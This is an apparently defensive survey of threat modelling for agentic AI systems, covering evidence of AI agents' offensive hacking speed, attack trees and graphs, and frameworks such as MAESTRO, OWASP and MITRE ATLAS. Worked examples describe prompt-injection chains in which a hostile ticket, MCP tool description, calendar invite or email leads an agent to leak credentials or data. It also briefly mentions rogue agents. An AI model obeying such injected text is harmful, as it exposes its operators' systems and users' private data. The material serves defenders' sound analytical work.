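The evidence for agents' speed is strong because it comes from both a controlled test and a real intrusion. In AISI's ranges and ExploitGym, the better models kept making progress for hours, and Unit 42 saw attackers' agents working in parallel. These findings do not show whether agents can succeed against a well-defended network with an alert security team.

AISI acknowledged in its work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy partly addressed this with automated security controls, but Thesis9 notes that no security team was monitoring the network or responding. The test therefore does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could avoid detection or keep its access while defenders tried to remove it.

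Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, has the most direct evidence on hardened targets. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

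GPT-6 Astra still got through Zero Energy in every completed run. The results can both be right, because AISI's network was hardened by ordinary standards and had no people defending it. The flat evasion score suggests that watching for intruders is still worth the money, but it doesn't support broader conclusions, because Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and not the later GPT-6.2. AISI describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

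Agents can find real weaknesses in carefully maintained systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several advanced models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several problems. Staff directed the search and had permission to run it, so the exercise doesn't show what an intruder could do before someone noticed.

Most current attackers do not seem to need to defeat strong defences. In September, Martin wrote that attacks had not risen to match the increase in software fixes. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to automated hacking tools combined with cheap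 open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

### Threats tested and threats only listed

Lists of threats to agents are much longer than the record of experiments. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 to compare the two. It describes each threat with four sets of labels, T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩: the parts of the system affected (S), the trust boundaries involved (B), the security properties violated (P) and the kinds of agent system on which someone has tested the threat (A). An attack that enters through a web page, alters an agent's memory and later causes an unauthorised payment gets labels for all of these instead of a single category.

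Baek and colleagues then looked closely at 22 studies that had run attacks and published code, data or other materials, along with 11 benchmarks:

| More often tested | Less often tested |
|---|---|
| Attacks through prompts and the model's reasoning | Attacks that persist over time |
| Attacks on an agent's memory | Attacks involving people and agents together |
| Attacks through tools | Attacks across complex groups of agents |
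| Systems with one agent | Long sequences and failures of a whole system |

The right-hand column nearly describes an attack chain. A threat modeller can therefore find good experiments on how a ticket might hijack the support agent, but far fewer on how the hijacked agent influences other agents over the following week. Ten of the 11 benchmarks come from studies among the 22, so they are not independent confirmation. Baek and colleagues also limit their findings to the studies they selected, and requiring public materials would exclude many company investigations.

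The notation records which boundaries an attack crosses but not in what order, so two attacks with the same labels could need quite different defences. The labels help identify untested areas, but tracing an attack path requires a map that shows direction.

Defences have a similar gap. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) identified 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards in 98 sources published up to July 2026. Those sources link a safeguard to a particular attack 660 times, but only 278 of the links (42%) rest on a direct assessment. A team that picks a defence from a published list should therefore check whether anyone has tested it against the attack they want to stop.

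### The attacker's time, patience and number of attempts

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). For a threat modeller, that means changing some assumptions about the attacker.

Defenders now have only hours to respond. Unit 42's attacker needed less than ten hours from start to finish, and GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy took just over five. An attack path should count as open if stopping it depends on someone reading an alert the next working day.

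Many systems have been safe in practice because people give up on searching ten thousand old documents for a password. An agent can do the search with little effort and return to it later with what it has learned elsewhere. Threat modellers should assume that an intruder will read everything within reach and try every credential it finds.

The number of attempts depends on the attacker's budget and on whether anyone intervenes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs through a network like Zero Energy, all of which could happen at the same time. That cost comes from a test with safeguards off. Most attackers cannot get that access from OpenAI, so they are more likely to use open-weight models. The Decoder reports in *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to five months on AISI's narrow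 hacking tasks. AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps.

When an attempt depends on luck, it is safest to assume that the attacker will keep trying until something stops them, as in the earlier arithmetic. Since nobody has shown how agents fare against an alert security team, it makes sense to trace each path twice, once with detection working and once without. Comparing the two results shows how much the company relies on its alarms. The support agent's company could then test that reliance by timing how quickly it can revoke the release pipeline's credential at three in the morning.

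## How attack trees and attack graphs find complete paths

An intruder with enough time can find routes through a system by trying everything within reach. Defenders can find many of the same routes first by modelling the system, using attack trees to work backwards from the attacker's goal and attack graphs to work forwards from what the attacker already has.

### A system with seven parts

Suppose the support agent's company draws the part of its system between a customer's ticket and production, the live product. In this invented system, the deployment role is the non-human identity that the release pipeline uses to put new software into production.

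```
                [Ticket]
                    |
                    v
             [Support agent]
              |           |
              v           v
         [Documents]  [Code change]
              |           |
              |           v
              |       [Build server]
              |           |
              v           v
            [Deployment role]
                    |
                    v
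              [Production]
```

Each box is something an attacker might read, write or control, and each arrow is a step that gives access to the next box.

| Step | What makes it possible | Whose system |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket → Support agent | The agent may follow instructions hidden in a ticket | The company's |
| Support agent → Documents | The agent can search every internal document | The company's |
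| Documents → Deployment role | An old document contains the role's credential | The company's |
| Support agent → Code change | The agent can propose edits, as intended | An outside code host's |
| Code change → Build server | The software that isolates automatic tests has an unknown flaw | The company's, running a supplier's software |
| Build server → Deployment role | The server stores the role's credential | The company's |
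| Deployment role → Production | The role can change the live product, as intended | The company's |

Only the step to the build server needs a software flaw. Nobody knows whether that flaw exists, so the company assumes it does and draws the arrow.

### Working backwards from a goal

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. The worked example there is opening a safe. Branches split until the analyst reaches steps simple enough to judge. At an OR node the attacker needs only one of the branches, and at an AND node the attacker needs all of them. With invented costs, the company's tree looks like this:

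- Change production (AND)
  - Use the deployment role: $100
  - Obtain the deployment role (OR)
    - Through the documents (AND)
      - Hijack the support agent: $200
      - Find and use the old credential: $30
    - Through the build server (AND)
      - Hijack the support agent: $200
      - Propose a code change: $30
      - Break the test isolation: $20,000
      - Take the stored credential: $50

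The analyst calculates costs from the bottom of the tree up. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. Obtaining the role costs $230 through the documents and $20,280 through the build server, so the OR node costs $230 and the whole attack costs $330. If the company revokes the old credential, the cheapest attack costs $20,380.

Whether that is enough depends on who might attack. Schneier advises combining the tree with what the analyst knows about attackers' money, skill and willingness to take risks. The analyst also needs to update the values as attacks become easier. If agents cut the cost of breaking the test isolation to $2,000, the remaining route would cost $2,380.

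Likelihoods can pass upward too, but the analyst has to watch for steps that several branches share. Suppose the hijack works half the time and, once it has worked, the rest of either route succeeds 80% of the time. Each route then has a 40% chance, and an attacker who tries both succeeds 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 48%, of the time. Treating the routes as independent would give 64%, which is impossible because neither route works without the hijack, and the hijack succeeds only 50% of the time.

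The hijack appears twice in the tree because each branch lists its own steps. In a large system, the same few steps can appear hundreds of times. A tree also contains only the attacks somebody thought of. Schneier suggests asking another person to add to the tree, then repeating the process, possibly over several months.

### Working forwards from the ticket

Each step in an attack graph is a rule with preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take the step, and results, which hold afterwards. To go from the documents to the deployment role, the attacker must be able to read the documents, and one of them must contain a working credential. The result is that the attacker can act as the role.

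An analyst can write such rules separately, without having any particular attack in mind, and leave a computer to join them. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, published a procedure for this in 2002:

1. List what the attacker has at the start, along with the relevant facts about the system.
2. Find every rule whose preconditions all hold.
3. Add the results of those rules to the list.
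4. Repeat the second and third steps until a round adds nothing new.

For the company's system, the rounds are:

| Round | Steps that become possible | New access |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | Ticket |
| 1 | Hijack the agent | Support agent |
| 2 | Search the documents; propose an edit | Documents, code change |
| 3 | Use the old credential; break the test isolation | Deployment role, build server |
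| 4 | Change the live product; take the credential from the build server | Production |
| 5 | Nothing further | None |

In round 4, the build server gives the attacker a second way to obtain the deployment role. The attacker already has the role, but the procedure records the second way anyway. Without that record, the graph would show only the quickest route. Following the records back from production gives two attack paths:

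- Ticket → Support agent → Documents → Deployment role → Production
- Ticket → Support agent → Code change → Build server → Deployment role → Production

A choke point is a step that many or all attack paths to a target must pass through. Analysts can look for choke points by deleting a box and running the procedure again. The attacker still reaches production without the documents, one round later, but cannot reach it without the deployment role, so the deployment role is a choke point.

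Deleting the support agent also blocks both paths, but the agent is a less useful choke point. Nobody has a reliable way to stop prompt injection, and a thief with an employee's login could read the documents without the agent, though they would still need the deployment role to change production. A choke point therefore depends on where the attacker starts, so the test is worth repeating from several starting points before spending money on a choke point.

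### The assumption that access is never lost

Analysts originally drew these graphs by hand. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* reproduces one by a team at Sandia National Laboratories as an example of whiteboard drawings that ran from floor to ceiling and wall to wall.

In 2002, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the drawing of attack graphs with a model checker, a program that searches a design for any sequence of events that leads to a forbidden condition (reprinted in Longstaff and Wing, 2004, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*). Each node in their graph described the state of the whole network at one moment, including what the intruder controlled, which computers could connect and whether an alarm had gone off.

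Every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, a problem called state explosion. Sheyner's first example needed 91 such facts and took about five seconds. The team then added two computers, four attack techniques and some other details, which raised the number of facts to 229. The resulting graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows, and took two hours to build. Model checking took only five minutes of that, and the team attributed the rest to its own graph-building code, so the two hours overstate the problem. But the network had only five computers, and an administrator can't read a graph with 68,364 arrows.

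Ammann and colleagues argued that such graphs contain more than an analyst needs. They assumed that an attacker who gains access never loses it, which they called monotonicity. The order in which the attacker gains access then doesn't matter, so the graph needs one node for each fact instead of one for each state. Sheyner's larger example would need at most 229 nodes. The worst-case work grows in proportion to the number of rules times the square of the number of facts. Doubling both multiplies the work by eight, whereas doubling the number of yes-or-no facts squares the number of possible states.

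The monotonicity assumption isn't strictly true. Ammann and colleagues mention an attack that uses up a connection on an intermediate computer, so the next attack can't use it. They thought a clever attacker could usually get round such obstacles. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding techniques from courses for penetration testers and had not met a case that seriously undermined the assumption. However, *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues in its abstract that methods built on monotonicity cannot represent real-world situations.

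For finding paths, the assumption that attackers never lose access errs mostly on the safe side. It can add routes that would fail in practice, but it should not hide routes that would work. However, it does hide the benefit of some defences. A credential that expires after five minutes looks the same in the graph as one that never expires, even though the attacker may not have time to use the short-lived one.

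Ammann and colleagues also left out the possibility that defenders detect the attacker, which Sheyner's team had included. In one of the examples from Sheyner's team, which used arbitrary detection rates, the attacker's best strategy had a 20% chance of reaching the target unnoticed. Monitoring traffic between the two target computers reduced this to 2.5%, while monitoring the final computer instead reduced it only to 16%.

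Sheyner's team also considered how to block every path when no single choke point exists. The defender must find a set of attack techniques that, if prevented, would leave the intruder no route. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Sheyner and Wing use standard algorithms to approximate it, since a defender can usually accept preventing one technique more than necessary.

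### MulVAL's facts and rules

Even with monotonicity, attack graphs remained a research tool for some time. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 computers. Analysts also had to enter the rules by hand, and working out the preconditions and results of one attack step could take from ten minutes to several hours.

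The same year, *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) described a system that separates facts from rules. The facts cover which programs run on which computers, which computers can connect, who has accounts, and which known flaws a scanner has found. The system applies 24 general rules to these facts. Under one rule, an attacker who can reach a program over the network can run code with that program's rights if the program has a flaw that lets outsiders run code. Because the rule doesn't mention any particular flaw, users can add a new flaw as a fact without rewriting the rule.

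MulVAL's logic engine took 15.8 seconds on a simulated network of 2,000 computers, although these were copies of three basic types. Scanning a single computer to gather the facts took nearly four minutes.

Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users. The scanner found four known flaws on the users' workstations, but an outside attacker could exploit only one, in an image-handling library. The administrators fixed that flaw and left the other three because exploiting them required an account on the workstations, which only trusted users had, and fixing them would have meant restarting machines that normally ran for months.

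That decision assumed that everyone with an account could be trusted. If one of those accounts had belonged to an agent that reads strangers' messages, a stranger might have been able to reach the three remaining flaws through that agent.

The original MulVAL could not have found the support agent's problem from its standard inputs. It had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data, because the vulnerability database did not record which data an attacker would get. Someone would have had to add a rule for credentials in documents and record that one document contained a credential. Identity graphs map accounts and roles as well as machines, so they can represent more attacks of this kind.

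### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs

Even in a network with no known flaws, a single unknown flaw can allow a serious attack. MulVAL's users could check for this by adding hypothetical flaws and seeing which attacks became possible. On a simulated network of 1,000 computers running 20 kinds of program, testing each hypothetical flaw on its own took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds.

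Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, developed a measure of security from a similar idea. It counts the fewest distinct unknown flaws that an attacker needs to reach a target. If F(p) is the set of unknown flaws that path p requires, then

k = the smallest value of |F(p)| over all paths p to the target,

where |F(p)| is the number of different flaws in the set. A higher k is better, because an attacker is less likely to have several suitable flaws at the same time.

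The word "distinct" matters because an attacker can use one flaw for several steps. In an example from the 2013 paper, an attacker wants to control a computer behind a firewall, and can first attack another computer that outsiders can contact. Both run the same remote-login software. One unknown flaw in that software would let the attacker take over the first computer and then the second, so k is 1. If the administrator stops outsiders from contacting the login software on the first computer, the attacker needs another flaw to get past the restriction, and k rises to 2. A scanner for known flaws would rate the network equally secure in both cases.

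For the support agent's company, revoking the old credential has this effect:

| | Unknown flaws needed through the documents | Unknown flaws needed through the build server | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the fix | Route closed | 1 | 1 |

Before the fix, k is 0, the smaller of 0 and 1. Prompt injection doesn't count towards k because it is a known weakness. An attacker could therefore reach production without finding a new software flaw.

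The company could try to raise k to 2 by moving the role's credential from the build server to a separate store. That would work only if breaking into the store required a different unknown flaw. If the same software protected the store and isolated the tests, one flaw might be enough to get past both protections, and k would remain 1.

The measure does not account for how likely each flaw is to exist, which Wang, Jajodia and colleagues deliberately assumed nobody can measure. But they noted that a network needs a higher k when more unknown flaws are available to attackers, and raising k now looks like the right adjustment. In ExploitGym, agents that started with one flaw often succeeded by finding a different one nearby. A k of 1 probably offers less protection against such agents than it did against attackers in 2013.

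Calculating the exact value of k is also intractable for a large network, as Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. They add that the original method assumes a complete attack graph. If the graph omits a route that needs no unknown flaws, k will be too high and the company will think it is safer than it is.

### Kill chains

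Many security teams describe attacks by stages instead of drawing routes. The best-known stage model is the kill chain that the US defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Its stages are reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (sending instructions to the compromised computer), and actions on objectives. A defender should be able to stop the attack by interrupting any stage.

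Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapted the model to attacks that work through a language model's input, which they call promptware:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | An injected prompt enters the model's input |
| Privilege escalation | The prompt makes the model do something it would normally refuse, which researchers call jailbreaking |
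| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which data and services it can reach |
| Persistence | The prompt remains in memory or stored data that the model will read again |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, applications or devices |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, takes money or causes other harm |

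In the 2011 model, the attacker starts with reconnaissance, studying the target from outside. Reconnaissance comes after entry in the promptware version, because the attacker can use the hijacked model to look around from inside. A defender who watches only for outsiders probing the network would miss this later reconnaissance.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents. In their abstract, they report at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages, but in their introduction they report at least 15. Either figure supports their main argument that prompt injection is often only the beginning of an attack.

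The evidence for a fixed sequence of seven stages is weaker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter essay with the same title, describes two demonstrations. In one, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to open a video-call application and stream video of the user. In the other, an email made an assistant copy the injected text and private data into new messages, which spread the attack to their recipients. Neither included reconnaissance or command and control.

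Real attacks also branch and loop. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent abandoned some approaches and later returned to earlier leads, which is hard to describe as a linear sequence. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip or combine stages, and offer the model as a tool for structured thinking instead of a rigid classification.

An attack on the support agent's company can also skip a stage. The agent normally searches documents as part of its job, so an attacker may not need to jailbreak the model before asking it to look for a credential. A defence that detects jailbreaks could therefore miss this attack. The stage names also don't distinguish between the two routes an attacker could take through the company. Both begin with initial access, continue with lateral movement and end with an action on the objective, but revoking the old credential closes only one.

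A stage model is still useful as a checklist, particularly for a team whose defences all aim to keep injected text out. Schneier and colleagues recommend assuming that initial access will happen and preparing to stop the attack at a later stage. The team needs a map of its own system to decide where to stop it.

### Graphs for systems that contain agents

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose such a map in their survey of attacks on agents. The nodes of their causal threat graph are stages in the agent's processing or states of the system, and the arrows show how compromising one node can lead to compromising another. Each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and its precondition. A typical path starts at a web page the attacker controls, passes through the model, which issues a harmful tool command, and ends with an altered file. The analyst can also mark the arrows that a defence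 might block.

The survey defines a measure on this graph, the Privilege Escalation Distance (PED). If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, then

PED = the smallest value of dist(u, π) for any u in U and any π in Π,

where dist(u, π) is the number of arrows on the shortest path from u to π. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a higher PED as more barriers between an outsider and a privileged action.

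The company's PED is 4 when the ticket is the untrusted input and a change to production is the privileged action. Revoking the old credential raises PED only to 5, although it raises the cost of the cheapest attack in the tree from $330 to $20,380. PED normally counts every arrow as one step, whether the step needs an ordinary document search or an unknown software flaw. The company could also raise PED to 5 by passing the agent's searches through another program that checked nothing, which would not make the system any safer.

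The result also depends on what the company considers privileged. If opening a code change counts, PED is 2 both before and after the fix. A shortest path also doesn't show how many other paths exist. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues report this criticism of similar, earlier network measures. PED may be useful for noticing that an update has shortened the path from a stranger's text to a dangerous tool. It is a poor basis for comparing two fixes, where k or an estimate of cost would be better.

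Causal threat graphs are acyclic, meaning that their arrows never lead back to an earlier node. Agents work in loops, however, and text that an agent saves today may influence it next week. An analyst can draw the agent as two nodes, one for before it saves the text and one for after. The round-by-round procedure also handles loops, because regaining access the attacker already has adds nothing.

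Agents' variable behaviour is harder to represent. In a conventional attack graph, a step works whenever its preconditions hold, but the same injected ticket may influence the support agent in one run and fail in the next. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend testing each case several times and counting it as a success if any run succeeds, to approximate the attacker's advantage. Under this rule, an attack graph would include an arrow for every step that worked at least once in testing.

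Leaving an arrow out requires stronger evidence than including one. If an injection works 2% of the time and the runs are independent, a team that tests it 100 times still has a 13% chance of seeing no success. Keeping the arrow is therefore safer unless ordinary software outside the model blocks the step, for example by denying the agent permission to search the document store.

An agent's tools can change while it is running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the graph as fixed for each deployment, but if an administrator connected the support agent to the staff chat system at noon, that morning's graph would be missing every path through the chat system. They recommend repeating security tests as models, prompts and policies change, and a company could recalculate its attack graph at the same time. MulVAL's speed suggests that the calculation need not be an obstacle.

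The company also has to know that the tool has changed. If the agent can install or connect to tools by itself, the graph should include every tool it has permission to add, as well as its current tools.

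## How threat modelling methods for agentic systems trace an attack

An attack graph contains only the steps entered into it. In an ordinary network, scanners supply many of them, but no scanner can list everything that text from a stranger might make an agent do. Since early 2025, security practitioners have published several methods for working this out. Some help an analyst follow an attack from one part of a system to the next, while others help the analyst avoid overlooking a part of the system or a known type of attack.

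### Schneider's five zones

Schneider, whose imagined STRIDE review passed every component of an EchoLeak-style system, has published the most detailed procedure for following paths. The analyst divides the agent's working cycle into five zones, then works out where hostile text could enter, what it could trigger and where it could spread. In a 2026 talk, Schneider added how far a designer should trust each zone:

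| Zone | What it contains | How far to trust it | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompts, emails, documents, tool descriptions | Not at all | Tickets and retrieved documents |
| Planning | The model's reading of its goal and its choice of tools | Not at all for instructions found in the input | The decision to search or propose an edit |
| Tools | Database queries, file access, running code | Only as far as the current task requires | Document search, code changes |
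| Memory | The conversation, saved preferences | Uncertain, since earlier users may have influenced it | Anything kept from earlier tickets |
| Communication between agents | Messages from other agents | No more than the worst input the other agent has read | None at present |

Every hand-over between zones is a trust boundary. At the boundary between tools and memory, for example, the analyst checks whether unverified tool results can end up in permanent storage.

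The fifth zone matters most when agents have very different powers. Schneider imagines a customer service system in which a triage agent reads customers' messages, a knowledge agent looks things up and a transaction agent changes accounts. A hidden instruction in a message passes from the triage agent through the knowledge agent to the transaction agent, which alters an account because it trusts the agent that sent the request. Each agent does its normal job, so someone monitoring only one of them would see nothing odd. Schneider proposes preventing the triage agent from instructing the transaction agent directly and having a person approve sensitive changes.

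### Eight steps in three phases

In the first phase, discovery, the analyst maps the system onto the zones (step 1), lists every way an attacker could get content into each zone (step 2), and traces concrete attacks through the system (step 3). At each point in an attack, the analyst considers what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what would happen if that defence failed.

In the formalisation phase, the analyst turns the most serious attacks into attack trees (step 4) and labels each node with a risk from an OWASP list (step 5). The analyst then chooses controls using AIUC-1, an audited security standard for agents (step 6).

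To validate those controls, the analyst supposes that an attacker has bypassed each one, that it is misconfigured, or that the attacker knows about it and adapts (step 7). Schneider puts this step after the choice of controls so that the analyst has something to challenge. Finally, the analyst checks each type of agent session for the "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, and uses published lists to find what the threat model has missed (step 8).

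A tree also needs a precise goal. "Attacker compromises the agent" is too vague, and in Schneider's experience it leads a workshop to list every control anyone has heard of. A better goal is a sentence that names the attacker, what they want and what harm follows. For the support agent, one might be "As a customer, I want the agent to show me a credential, so that I can change the live product." Schneider also has the team treat every agent as a possible adversary, both as one that has gone rogue and as one that someone has hijacked, a case teams tend to forget.

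### An attack tree for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for language models to find and use outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and describes each one, including its purpose and the information it needs. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so whoever writes them can try to give the agent instructions.

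Schneider's example is a developer's assistant that uses MCP to reach code repositories, build systems and cloud services. The attacker has written an MCP server and wants the developer's credentials in order to release software with a hidden backdoor. The simplified tree looks like this:

- Steal the credentials and release backdoored software (AND)
  - The developer installs a malicious MCP server
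  - Malicious instructions reach the agent (OR)
    - A tool's description contains them
    - A legitimate tool changes after the developer approves it
  - The server has access to stored credentials
  - The agent can send data to an outside server

| Condition | Weakness | Whose system | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious server installed | Trust in an unchecked supplier | The attacker's server, connected to the developer's agent | A place among the agent's tools |
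| Instructions reach the agent | Prompt injection | The developer's | Influence over the agent's plan |
| Credentials within reach | Broad permission | The developer's | The developer's access to other systems |
| Data can leave | Missing limit on outgoing connections | The developer's | Delivery of the credentials |

Preventing any one of the four conditions stops the theft. For example, the developer can record a digital fingerprint of each tool's description at approval and reject the tool if the fingerprint later changes. But as step 7 shows, an attacker who takes over a server can change what the tool does without changing its description, so the fingerprint still matches. The developer therefore also needs to isolate the server, deny it access to credentials and restrict outgoing connections.

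In the talk, Schneider recommends ranking controls by how many paths each one blocks relative to the effort it takes. He suggests that one list of permitted destinations could stop data from leaving in the MCP attack, an attack through the customer service agents, and EchoLeak. This is too optimistic, because EchoLeak got past such a list by using a permitted service, and the fuller MCP tree in Schneider's slides includes the same way out.

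The slides also assign sample success rates to controls: one filter blocks about 85% of injections and another check blocks about 70%. If the two worked independently, 4.5% of attempts would get past both, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Two controls that examine the same text probably fail on some of the same attacks. Strictly limiting what the server can reach is safer than adding a third filter.

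The simplified tree's goal includes releasing backdoored software, but its four conditions cover only the theft of the credentials, not their use. The tree also requires the server to be malicious from the start, which does not fit the branch where a legitimate tool changes later. The version in the slides fixes both problems by making theft the whole goal and allowing for a server that the attacker has taken over. But it still ends when the credentials are stolen, although much of the damage would begin then.

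### MAESTRO's layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, introduced a method called MAESTRO that divides the technology around an agent into seven layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | One agent impersonates another |
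| 6. Security and compliance | Protection across all the layers | An attacker takes over an AI security tool |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | False data hides an attack |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Lateral movement between servers |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software used to build agents | Malicious code in a library |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | Someone plants hostile documents |
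| 1. Foundation models | The underlying language model | A hidden backdoor in the model |

The analyst sorts the system's components into the layers, looks for threats in each layer, and then for threats that cross layers. The remaining three steps are to assess the risks, plan the defences, and implement and monitor them. In Huang's example of a chain, an attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure (layer 4), plants false data in an agent's data store (layer 2) and so corrupts the next version of the model (layer 1).

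MAESTRO can therefore describe an attack chain, but Huang gives much more help with finding threats within a layer than with linking them. For the third step, Huang lists five types of cross-layer threat, including lateral movement and data leakage, and advises analysing how layers interact. Even checking all 42 ordered pairs of layers would not show an analyst whether a particular document contains a particular credential.

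*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, a program that attempts to automate joining separate weaknesses into an attack path. TITO scans an agent's source code for model calls, tools and data flows. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in an assistant that could run commands, use files and query a database. Four of the threats were medium-severity gaps where data crossed a trust boundary without a check. TITO joined these gaps into one path from a user's message, through the model's choice of tool, to the database and the host computer.

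The example shows how joining findings can change their priority. But Leath and Huang built the tool and chose the target, which they call representative, and they do not report comparing the attack paths it found with a human analyst's. TITO covers mainly the first three layers because it reads code. It can limit its report to the threats that a code change introduces, so it could warn the support agent's company when a developer's edit gives the agent a new tool. It would probably miss a tool that an administrator connected through a settings page, and it could not detect a credential in an internal document.

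### OWASP's guide and list of ten risks

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies its catalogue of agent threats to real multi-agent systems. It combines the catalogue with MAESTRO, so the analyst can look up known threats layer by layer. Schneider uses the guide late in the process to check that the threat model covers unpredictable behaviour, autonomy, agents' identities and communication between agents. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) found gaps in the OWASP guide's coverage, including unsafe escalation through delegation and covert coordination between agents.

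In December 2025, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced a shorter list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025).

| Risk | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Someone else's text redirects the agent's plan |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a tool in a way its designer did not intend |
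| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent has or inherits too many rights |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component is malicious or compromised |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Hostile data affects later work |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | One agent trusts another without checking |
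| 8. Cascading failures | A failure in one agent spreads to others |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions out of fatigue or misplaced trust |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose or operates without approval |

The list gives teams shared names for what they find and directs them to advice on defences. It does not show how the risks connect in a particular system, and Schneider calls it "a checklist with no map" when it is used without the zones.

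An attack's label may not show which defence it needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses OWASP's older list for language models to examine five documented attacks. Attacks with the same label affected different layers and needed different defences. The newer list could have the same problem, since its label "identity and privilege abuse" could describe a credential in an old document, a role with too many rights, or a faulty permission check.

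### MITRE ATLAS and known techniques

ATLAS is the AI version of MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. It groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as lateral movement. The September 2025 edition, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. It also introduced a grade for the strength of the evidence that each technique works. "Feasible", for instance, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. ATLAS now changes every month, and MITRE (2026) has added a filter that separates established techniques from emerging ones.

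ATLAS is good for reconstructing past attacks. MITRE (2026) used it to analyse incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. MITRE matched the events to ATLAS techniques, mapped their order and identified the techniques that attackers depended on, which it called choke points. These choke points come from the recorded incidents, so a company would still have to check whether its own system has other attack routes.

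To use ATLAS before an attack, the analyst chooses a known attack and tests whether each step would work on the company's system. This requires detailed knowledge of every component, and the analyst has to start again for each new attack. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks recommended in April 2026 that teams assess ATLAS. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

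### Starting from what needs protection

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), reverses this process. It starts with the assets, the things that need protection, and records what an attacker could do to each one. It lists eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, the model's parameters, the criteria for testing or monitoring the model, the results of those tests, and the settings used to build it.

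For each asset, the analyst chooses from nine capabilities. Four involve reading, from seeing the whole asset to observing only that something uses it, and four involve writing, from changing anything in it to adding material without being able to read the rest. The ninth is blocking users from accessing the asset.

The ability to add to data without being able to read it is especially important for agents. The developer of an MCP tool can change its entire description but can't see the user's request. When the software combines the two, the developer's text becomes part of the model's input, which is enough for a prompt injection.

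The analyst collects these capabilities into what Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the adversary's footprint, F. Each known attack t has a set of requirements R(t), consisting of pairs (a, c), where a is an asset and c is the weakest capability over it that the attack needs. The attack is possible if

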